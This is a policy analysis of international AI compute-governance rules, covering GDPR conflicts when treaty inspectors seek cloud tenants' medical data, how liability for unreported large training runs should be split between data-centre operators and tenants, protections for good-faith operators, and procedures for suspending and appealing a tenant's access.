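Suppose a European company is training a model to find tumors, using scans of two million patients with the names removed. It rents 400 H100-equivalents for 30 days from a US operator whose facility is in state A, outside Europe. At a third of the chips' top speed, the run takes about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP. An agreement with a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP wouldn't cover it, but the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would. They allow special treatment for medical technology, but for a run of this size they mention only a presumption of approval, so inspectors might still ask to see the scans.

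The GDPR applies to the tenant wherever it rents chips, because the tenant is established in the EU. To send the scans to state A, the tenant needs a legal ground for the transfer. Companies often use standard contract terms approved by the European Commission. These terms require the operator to notify the tenant of government requests for data where the law allows, check whether each request is legal, challenge it if there are good reasons to, and disclose as little as possible.

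| What the inspectors ask for | What the operator may do | What the tenant must do |
|---|---|---|
| Company name, number of chips, dates | Hand it over if A's law requires it | Accept this in the contract |
| Names and passports of the company's owners | Decide as controller, with its own legal basis; a transfer ground too if the records are in Europe | Tell the owners where their details may go |
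| Power and chip readings | Hand them over after removing user names | Accept this in the contract |
| Code and FLOP estimate | Refer the inspectors to the tenant | Supply them after checking the code for patient details |
| Patient scans | Refuse without the tenant's instructions, and notify it | Find a legal basis, a ground for health data and a transfer ground; possibly ask the hospitals |
| Saved copies of the model | The same as for the scans | The same, unless it can show that nobody could extract patient data |

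The tenant can't solve the problem by asking two million patients for consent. Many would be impossible to find, and the European Data Protection Board considers consent usually inappropriate when an authority uses its official powers. Removing names may not be enough either, because software can sometimes reconstruct a recognizable face from a head scan.

The operator faces its first conflict if state A orders it to open the tenant's storage. The MIRI draft's 24-hour deadline for admitting inspectors to a suspected site leaves little time for the legal challenge the contract requires. If the operator obeys, it may break its contract, and the tenant may have to stop sending data to A. If it refuses, it could lose its license in A. An operator without the encryption keys can't read the files and can say so, but A will then turn to the tenant.

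A US warrant could cause another conflict if the operator has a European subsidiary that manages the tenant's account and keeps a backup of the scans. If US investigators order the American parent to produce the backup, the parent will ask the subsidiary for it. In the European Data Protection Board's view, Article 48 doesn't cover this request, because the order went to a company in the investigators' own country. But sending the files to the parent is still a transfer that must meet the GDPR's other conditions. The subsidiary may have to refuse, while a US judge treats the backup as data under the parent's control. If the warrant comes with a secrecy order, the operator may not be able to tell the tenant.

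A less obvious problem arises when the rental ends. The tenant, as controller, tells the operator to delete the scans, but the inspectors want the operator to preserve them as evidence. The GDPR lets a processor keep the data only if EU or member state law requires it, so an order from A is not enough. A treaty that requires operators to preserve files needs matching legislation in the EU, or it should let the tenant keep the evidence instead of the operator.

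The tenant can also face conflicting demands from two authorities. Its privacy regulator can forbid the access that the MIRI draft makes a condition of approval, and GDPR fines for unlawful transfers can reach 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 20 million euros, whichever is higher. The threat of foreign sanctions isn't a dependable defense. In one case, the European Data Protection Board considered people's rights more important than a company's interest in avoiding such sanctions.

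A badly written agreement could keep medical tenants out of some countries altogether. For example, before sending medical scans to a data center in country A, a tenant must assess whether A's laws would undermine the scans' protection. If A had promised foreign inspectors access to all training data, the tenant might have to conclude that it couldn't rent there, even if no inspector had ever asked for a scan.

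### Ways to avoid the conflict

The best solution is a check that doesn't require seeing the customer's data. Inspectors can compare the operator's records with the tenant's FLOP estimate, ask for the number and size of the scans, read the code, and test it on invented patient data. Heim and colleagues designed their scheme around non-confidential data for similar reasons, though they still consider privacy in globally spread data centers an open problem. At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, these checks would probably settle most cases. However, inspectors couldn't rule out that the folder labeled "scans" contains something else, such as the answers of a more advanced model that the tenant wants to copy.

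If inspectors do need to read customer data, they could do so in the host state without taking any of it away. This lowers the risk of a leak and may satisfy a law against exporting the data. It doesn't settle the question under the GDPR, because letting a foreign official read a file on a screen also gives that official access to the data. In the tumor case, the scans have already left Europe, so a review in A would add another group of foreign readers. A review of the tenant's own copy in Europe would be easier to defend.

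The tenant's government could also act as an intermediary. Its officials would examine the scans and report only whether they matched the tenant's description. This fits the European procedure for agreements between authorities, and under China's laws, foreign requests also go through Chinese authorities. However, other states would have to trust officials who may want to protect a national company. Those states could reduce the problem by writing the questions and choosing the sample of files. The tenant could also give them a hash of the whole collection before the run, so that neither the tenant nor its government could replace the files later. A foreign inspector would then learn, for example, that 500 randomly chosen files were all chest scans without seeing any of them.

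Having the tenant report to its home state is simpler. The European company would file its full report at home, and its government would send A and the treaty body a version without personal data. The company would deal with a regulator that already has authority over it. But as under any rule based on the tenant's nationality, the home state would need the operator's figures from A, and it might not have joined the agreement. It could also leave reports unread for months.

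A treaty clause on personal data would make all of these arrangements more secure, and an agreement that uses the last two needs one. The clause should specify which data inspectors may request and from whom. It should make non-content checks the default and allow access to content only for a specific, recorded reason. It should limit use of the data to checking compliance, so that an immigration office or an insurer could never get the scans. It should also set a deletion date, restrict further sharing, and let patients complain to an independent body that can order the treaty body to delete data. For health data, the EU would also need to recognize in its own law that the inspections serve a substantial public interest.

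Such limits would slow inspections, and a dishonest tenant might mix patient files with forbidden training data to get extra protection. To address this, the clause could let the national authority separate out the patient files and could give inspectors quicker access to the rest.

### Would the clause survive in court?

The Schrems judgments are the best guide to how the EU's Court of Justice might treat such a clause. Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer, complained that Facebook sent his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could access it. In 2015 the Court struck down Safe Harbor, the European Commission decision that had allowed such transfers. It held that the destination must offer protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, and that general access to the content of communications violates the core of the right to privacy. In 2020 it struck down the replacement,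 Privacy Shield, because US surveillance was not limited to what was strictly necessary and Europeans had no independent body with binding powers to hear their complaints. The Court left the standard contract terms in force, but companies that use them must check the law of the destination country and stop the transfers if the data would not be adequately protected.

Both judgments concerned Commission decisions. An international agreement ranks higher in law, but the Court would probably still reject a weak clause in one. In 2017 the Court reviewed a draft agreement with Canada on airline passenger records and found that the EU couldn't conclude it as written. Among other problems, the draft allowed transfers of sensitive data without a sufficiently precise justification.

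The MIRI draft would be vulnerable on several of these points. The treaty body would have the right to see all the training data without suspecting a violation, and Article IV doesn't exclude personal data from what the treaty body shares with the United States and China. The draft also gives patients nobody to complain to. Its confidentiality safeguards would count in its favor, but they mainly prevent leaks and don't limit how many patients' records an inspector may read.

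Defenders of the draft could argue that it aims to prevent human extinction, a weightier purpose than any the Court has considered. The Court has accepted serious intrusions for a limited time when a state faces a genuine threat to national security. But even a grave purpose doesn't justify more access than is necessary. If power readings, code review and a sample checked by the national authority would tell inspectors what they need to know, a judge is likely to ask why they need two million scans. A general right to read the data will become harder to defend as the non-content checks improve.

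The more limited clause has a reasonable chance. Its weakest point would probably be the complaints body, because international organizations usually have immunity from national courts. A September 2025 judgment by the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, is encouraging on this point. It upheld the successor to Privacy Shield, partly because the judges considered a special US review court independent enough. Philippe Latombe, the French politician who brought the case, appealed. A treaty could set up a similar tribunal whose judges the treaty body can't dismiss and whose orders it must obey.

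Sharing customer data with China and the United States would be harder to defend, since the clause would have to bind their intelligence agencies as well as the treaty body. The safest version would give both governments the inspectors' conclusions and no patient-level data. If the EU planned to join, it or a member state could ask the Court for an opinion on the text before signing. If the Court found the text incompatible with EU law, the parties would then negotiate further. If the Court ruled against the clause after the EU had signed, the EU could still owe the other parties access that its companies were forbidden to give.

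## Who answers for a violation: operator, tenant or both

Suppose the large tenant in the example facility trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and never reports it, and the host state finds out six months later. The state will want to fine somebody. If criminals have meanwhile used the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital will want compensation. A fine can punish a broken rule even if nobody was harmed, while compensation requires a victim and somebody who can afford to pay. The best rule for deciding who is fined may therefore be a poor one for deciding who pays compensation.

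The MIRI draft mostly leaves national law to decide whether the operator, the tenant or both answer for a violation. Operators and tenants could then avoid punishment by operating or renting in countries that punish only the other party, so an agreement should set a common rule.

### Four ways to assign liability

The simplest rule makes the operator alone answer for everything that happens in its building. The authorities can always find the operator, and it has a license and expensive chips they could seize. It can also spread the cost by charging large tenants more. But it may turn away tenants it has no reason to suspect. Suppose it expects $35 million in profit from the example tenant's $173 million rental and sees a 10 percent chance that the tenant will break the rules. If the authorities catch every violation, the operator does better to refuse the tenant whenever the fine is above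 $350 million. A tenant that does break the rules, meanwhile, risks only what the operator can recover from it under their contract.

Making only the tenant liable seems fairer, because the tenant started the run, knew its size and purpose, and keeps the model. The EU, California and New York already place their AI duties on developers. However, the tenant may be a shell company with no assets, and its owners may have closed it by the time the fine arrives. The operator would also have little reason to check its own readings, because it would keep the rent even if the tenant broke the rules.

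Under a third rule, each company answers for what it controls and knows. The operator pays if it declared too few chips or skipped an identity check, and the tenant pays if it lied about the run. This gives each company a reason to take the precautions that are easiest for it. But it also leads to more disputes, because the authorities have to prove who knew what and each company will blame the other. A victim might have to sue both to collect the full amount.

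The last rule, joint and several liability, makes both companies liable for the whole penalty and all damages. A victim can collect everything from either company, and the one that pays can sue the other for its share. This protects victims best, since only one of the companies has to be able to pay. It also gives the operator and the tenant a reason to watch each other before the run. But afterward it gives both a reason not to report a violation, because an operator that does so exposes itself to the full penalty. Making the operator alone liable has the same flaw. Either rule would need a large penalty reduction for a company that reports a violation.

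The same company could also be fined several times for one violation if the host state, the operator's home state and the tenant's home state each punished it. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, the European Commission should take account of earlier fines on the same company for the same facts, so that the total stays proportionate. An AI agreement could include a similar rule.

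### Strict liability, knowledge and reasonable care

An agreement also has to specify whether a company must be at fault.

Under strict liability, a party pays for damage even if it did nothing wrong. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Consolidated Text of the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (1997) applies this standard to nuclear operators, calling their liability "absolute". A victim has to prove only that a nuclear incident at the operator's installation, or involving its material, caused the damage. With narrow exceptions, nobody else is liable, so victims can't sue the supplier of a faulty valve. The operator can recover the money only under a written contract that allows it or from an individual who caused the incident on purpose. The operator's few defenses include war and insurrection.

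The convention also lets a state cap the operator's liability, normally at no less than 300 million Special Drawing Rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or roughly $400 million. The operator must carry insurance, and the state covers valid claims that the insurance can't pay, up to the cap.

Sending every claim to one company works for a reactor because the operator runs it and knows what is inside. A cloud operator knows much less about a tenant's model, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which data center trained the model used in it. Late claims are also a problem. Victims of a nuclear incident generally have 30 years to claim for death or injury and ten years for other damage. If a forbidden model did harm after ten years, an operator that kept its records for seven would no longer have any showing who trained it.

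Strict liability suits simple duties better. A declaration of chips is either right or wrong, and the operator can count them, so a modest fixed fine for errors would avoid arguments about intent. Under the nuclear convention, a state may let a carrier of nuclear material take the operator's legal place if the carrier asks and the operator agrees. A host state could similarly let a large tenant take over the operator's liability for the blocks of chips it rents.

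Under EU rules, a hosting service's liability depends on what it knows. Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Liability of Providers of Intermediary Services*, protects a company that stores information for customers if it doesn't actually know of illegal activity or content. It can still face a claim for damages if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must quickly remove the material or block access. It may find out through its own investigation or a sufficiently precise notice, according to Hannes Snellman's *Liability of providers of intermediary services*. Offering encryption doesn't by itself count as helping illegal activity, so a similar rule for data centers need not penalize operators for offering confidential computing.

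Article 6 covers storage, so it's unclear how far it would protect a company that rents out chips for training. Under *Recital 11*, the EU's AI Act leaves these liability rules unchanged. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* explains that EU courts also consider whether a host played a neutral or an active role. By analogy, an operator that only supplies machines would look neutral, but one whose engineers helped tune the training run would not.

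Holding companies liable only for violations they know about can reward them for not looking. US export rules try to prevent this by defining knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" (Hughes Hubbard, *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*) and having reason to know (A&O Shearman, *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded*). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) applies this standard to chips that may train Chinese companies' models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Companies may not "self-blind" to avoid needing a license. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* suggests that the statement puts cloud companies on notice, which may let the agency treat them as having known about some violations. The agency may also put a foreign company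 on its Entity List, which restricts exports to it, without finding a violation.

Whether a classifier's warning counts as knowledge should depend on how many tenants the operator checked. In the earlier example, the operator checked all 5,000 tenants, and only one flag in 251 was correct. If it checks only the five tenants large enough for a covered run, at the same false-alarm rate, and catches the guilty one, about five flags in six are correct, which is much closer to a high probability.

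Bank due diligence is based on a standard of reasonable care. Under international rules, banks should keep records, verify identities and act against illicit flows of money, as Heim and colleagues describe. A bank doesn't normally break these rules just because a customer fooled it, but it can break them by running inadequate checks. Operators could have a similar duty. US guidance for chip exporters already recommends extra review of data centers that can run at least 10 megawatts of advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. Ten megawatts can power nearly 8,000 H100s in their servers.

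American courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947:

B < P × L

A company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the possible loss multiplied by how much the precaution lowers the chance of it. If a background investigation costs $200,000 and lowers the chance of a violation by one percentage point, skipping it is careless when a violation would do more than $20 million of harm. The formula is little help if the loss is human extinction, because almost any precaution would then be worth its cost. An agreement should therefore list the checks operators are expected to make, so that they can tell when they have done enough.

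### Six hard cases

The table applies the four rules to the same six cases. It assumes that the operator is strictly liable where it answers alone or both companies answer, and that the standard is reasonable care where each company answers for its own part.

| Case | Operator alone | Tenant alone | Each for its own part | Both for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant lies and the operator could not have known | The operator pays for a lie it couldn't detect | The tenant pays | The tenant pays | The operator may have to pay first and sue the tenant |
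| The operator ignores obvious signs | The operator pays and the tenant escapes | The tenant pays and the operator escapes | Each pays for its own breach | Either may have to pay everything |
| The tenant hides its total across two providers | Both operators may owe money for a run neither could see whole | The tenant pays | The tenant pays; an operator pays only if it neglected its checks or report | All three may owe everything |
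| Operator and tenant are one firm or close partners | One firm pays; with partners, the developer escapes | One firm pays; with partners, the operator escapes | Each pays, if the authorities can prove its part | Both pay, whoever did what |
| A reseller disappears | The operator pays | Nobody pays until the authorities find the tenant | The operator pays only if it failed to check the reseller | The operator probably pays everything |
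| The tenant is a government | The operator pays for the government's run | Immunity may block the fine | The operator pays only for its own breach | The operator probably pays everything |

The first two cases favor making each company answer for its own part. In the first, a tenant misstates which model it started from. The operator's records can't show this, so fining the operator wouldn't have prevented the lie. In the second, the tenant described earlier reports 90 days of inference while the readings show training, and the operator files the readings and says nothing. The tenant should answer for the lie and the operator for ignoring the readings. The operator's fine should exceed its profit from the rental, or it would still gain by saying nothing.

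Suppose a tenant rents 20,000 chips from each of two cloud operators and uses them to train one model with about 10^26 operations. Nuclear operators are jointly and severally liable for damage that courts can't reasonably separate, and an oil pollution convention on Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide has the same rule for the owners of two ships that both spill oil. But a shipowner can usually find out that its own ship is leaking, whereas each cloud operator sees only its half of the training run, and that half may look legal.

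A fairer test is whether each operator filed its own report. At top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 20,000 chips could perform 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. Under the size trigger suggested earlier, both operators would have to name this tenant, and the authority could add the two figures together. The tenant would need to divide its 40,000 chips among at least four operators to stay below the trigger at each one. An operator that knowingly helped with the split should be liable for the whole run.

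Nuclear law has a rule that could help when a reseller disappears. When nuclear material goes from one installation to another, the sender generally remains liable until the receiver accepts liability in a written contract or, if the contract doesn't cover it, takes charge of the material. A cloud operator could likewise remain responsible for identifying the end user until a licensed reseller accepted that duty in writing. The reseller should also deposit a bond that the authorities could collect if it disappeared. Because the bond wouldn't identify who ran the job, the reseller should also leave an up-to-date customer list in a sealed file with the host state.

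A government tenant is the hardest case. If the host state's defense ministry trains the model, a fine only moves money within the government. Another state's ministry could claim immunity in the host state's courts. The nuclear convention prevents governments from using immunity to block claims, but they can still use it to resist seizure of their assets. The convention also excludes installations used for non-peaceful purposes. An AI agreement should copy neither that exclusion nor the EU's exemption for defense data centers.

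Each state should answer directly under the treaty for runs by its ministries. Operators should also require foreign government tenants to waive immunity in the rental contract. If a government legally forces an operator to stay silent, fining the operator would do little good, and the other parties to the treaty would have to raise the matter with that government.

### When the operator and the tenant are linked

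Heim and colleagues think operators and developers have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports when they are the same firm or close partners, because both benefit from faster AI progress. Their examples in 2024 were Google's data centers for its own products, OpenAI's ties to Microsoft and Anthropic's ties to Amazon. They don't accuse any of these companies of false reporting.

Heim and colleagues suggest more outside scrutiny and reporting for cloud companies, and a whistleblower scheme. In the longer term, they propose prudential rules, like those that keep banks sound, to ensure that these companies are fit to check their customers. A company might have to follow the rules to keep its operating license or to buy advanced chips. The rules should keep operators sufficiently independent of their customers, and antitrust law could limit the partnerships with the strongest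 incentives to collude. If a developer runs its own data center, the regulator may need to inspect it directly. Heim and colleagues think governments could learn from their experience with corporations that run their own banks.

Heim and colleagues offer these as ideas for further work, and none has a record of stopping a hidden training run. Whistleblowers seem particularly useful within a single firm, because it can't easily hide a large run from the engineers who carry it out. Independence rules can't help there unless the firm splits in two. Direct inspection is probably the most dependable remedy, but it is less convenient than using operators as intermediaries.

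A firm that is both operator and tenant should owe the penalties for both roles. Otherwise, firms could save money by filling both roles themselves. An operator and tenant that are close partners should be jointly liable, and the authorities should be able to presume that each knew what the other knew, unless it can prove otherwise. The agreement would have to define a close partner. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a host loses its protection from liability if the customer acts under its "authority or control". That test would cover a subsidiary but might not cover a developer in which the operator owns a minority stake. The agreement could therefore also treat the two as close partners if the operator's stake exceeds a set limit, perhaps 10 percent, or if the operator receives a share of the model's revenue.

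The example tenant's 40 percent share of the building differs from a partnership because the operator doesn't own part of the tenant's business. Treating every such customer as a partner would make joint liability the norm for large rentals. Outside checks of the operator's records would address the conflict of interest more directly.

### Protecting operators that act in good faith

An honest operator needs protection from fines when a tenant deceives it, and from lawsuits when it reports or refuses a customer. Banks have some protection from such lawsuits. US law, for example, shields them from being sued by customers for reporting suspicious transactions. Article 7 of the Digital Services Act lets hosts investigate illegal content in good faith without losing their protection from liability just for doing so.

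An AI agreement could apply both ideas. Suppose an operator rejects a customer whose ownership papers look false but turn out to be genuine. If the operator followed the required procedure and recorded its reasons, it shouldn't owe damages. The customer should be able to take the papers to a public authority, which could clear the customer to rent. An operator that rejected everyone from a certain country without looking at their papers should get no protection.

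Vague protection may not reassure anyone, as uncertainty over US chip export rules illustrates. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other places, even if the chips go to another country. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce a newer, broader rule, and some companies wondered whether the older requirement had lapsed too. On May 31, 2026, the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed that the older requirement still applied.

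Some data centers might therefore already have held chips that had needed a license. The guidance let "bona fide operators" that otherwise followed the export rules continue to use, store, service and dispose of their chips "until further notice". It didn't define "bona fide operators". *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) points out that BIS also gave no timetable for further guidance.

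The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that "bona fide operators" could cover several kinds of data center business. At a site like Abilene, the term might mean the company that runs the building, the company that controls the chips, or both. The firm advises operators to review their obligations whenever they take on clients or add capacity. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* describes the clause as a limited, temporary reprieve for operators that already use the chips.

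The clause makes some sense, because shutting down a data center over a licensing mistake could hurt every tenant in it. But an operator can't be sure that it qualifies, or how long the protection will last. A treaty should name the party it protects and list the conditions. An operator could qualify if it:

- declared its chips and kept its logs;
- completed the required customer checks;
- reported every tenant above the size trigger;
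- acted on warnings within a fixed time; and
- had no ownership or revenue link to the tenant.

The operator would have to show that it met these conditions. Once it did, the authorities could fine it for the tenant's violation only if they proved that it knew about the violation or ignored obvious signs of it. The treaty body should also give several months' notice before changing the list.

### Who may suspend a tenant

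An authority may need to stop a run before anyone knows who is at fault. In 2024, Heim and colleagues found that the US government had no explicit power to make a cloud company stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be misused later. The powers in the rules they studied covered foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity, but not domestic developers. They suggest that a government might want to stop a run that uses more computing than approved, a deployed model that is causing harm, or a developer on the Entity List. They also call for formal rules on when a developer may lose access and for official channels between regulators and operators.

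The host state should be the only government that can give the operator a binding order, because its police and courts can reach the machines. The treaty body and the home states of the operator and the tenant could request a suspension, and the host state would have to answer within a day. The operator would then not have to choose between conflicting orders. A host state may protect a valuable customer, so the treaty body's council should be able to review a refusal quickly.

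The operator has the technical power to cut off an account, but the order of the steps matters in a shared facility:

1. The operator uses its log to match the order to the tenant's accounts and machines.
2. It blocks the tenant's outside connections, so that nobody can copy the model out.
3. It makes a protected copy of the tenant's stored files, including the latest saved state of the model.
4. It stops the machines in stages. In their servers, 40,000 H100s draw about 50 megawatts, and a sudden drop that large might disturb the power supply to other tenants.
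5. It keeps the machines reserved until the tenant has had a chance to appeal.

A tenant that saves its model every hour would lose at most an hour of training, worth about $80,000 in chip time. The operator should leave shared storage and network equipment running, which is easier if the large tenant has a separate zone. The tenant's customers are harder to protect. If a hospital uses a chatbot that runs on the suspended machines, the second step will cut off the hospital too. The order could let named services continue on a small number of monitored chips for a few days while their users find a replacement.

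### Appeals and mistaken orders

Heim and colleagues want developers to be able to appeal any suspension of service and to have a way to correct the problem. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a model for both sides' rights. Before the European Commission takes certain decisions about a very large online platform, the company should be able to see the file and comment. The Commission must protect confidential information but disclose enough for the company to understand the decision. The EU's Court of Justice can review the decision.

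An urgent suspension can't wait for a hearing, so the first hearing would have to follow soon afterward, perhaps within three days. The order might expire after ten days unless a judge extended it. If the evidence came from an intelligence agency, a lawyer with a security clearance could examine it for the tenant. A tenant that had only missed a deadline could file its report and resume under supervision. Bystander tenants need a faster procedure, because a hospital that loses its machines through a wrong log entry can't wait three days.

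A ten-day suspension of the example tenant would leave about $19 million of rented chip time unused. If the suspension order was a mistake, the tenant shouldn't owe rent for those days, and the party that caused the mistake should reimburse the operator. The host state would pay if its officials misread accurate evidence. The operator would bear the loss if its careless record-keeping led to the order, and the tenant would pay if its false report did. If another government supplied a bad tip, the host state could pay first and then recover the money from that government.

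Bystander tenants shouldn't have to work out who was at fault for a violation. Under the IAEA's text, victims can claim compensation without bringing a separate case for each source of money. A bystander tenant could claim from the host state in the same way, and the state would then recover the cost from whoever was responsible. However, an AI agreement shouldn't copy the nuclear convention's exclusion of some property on the operator's site, since that could deny bystanders compensation for their own machines and files.

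Officials might hesitate to stop a dangerous run if a mistake would cost their government $19 million. A compensation fund could make this less likely. A 1 percent charge on the example tenant's bill would raise about $1.7 million, so 11 or 12 rentals of that size would pay for one mistaken ten-day suspension. The fund should cover only honest mistakes, and the host state should pay from its own budget if its officials knowingly used false evidence.
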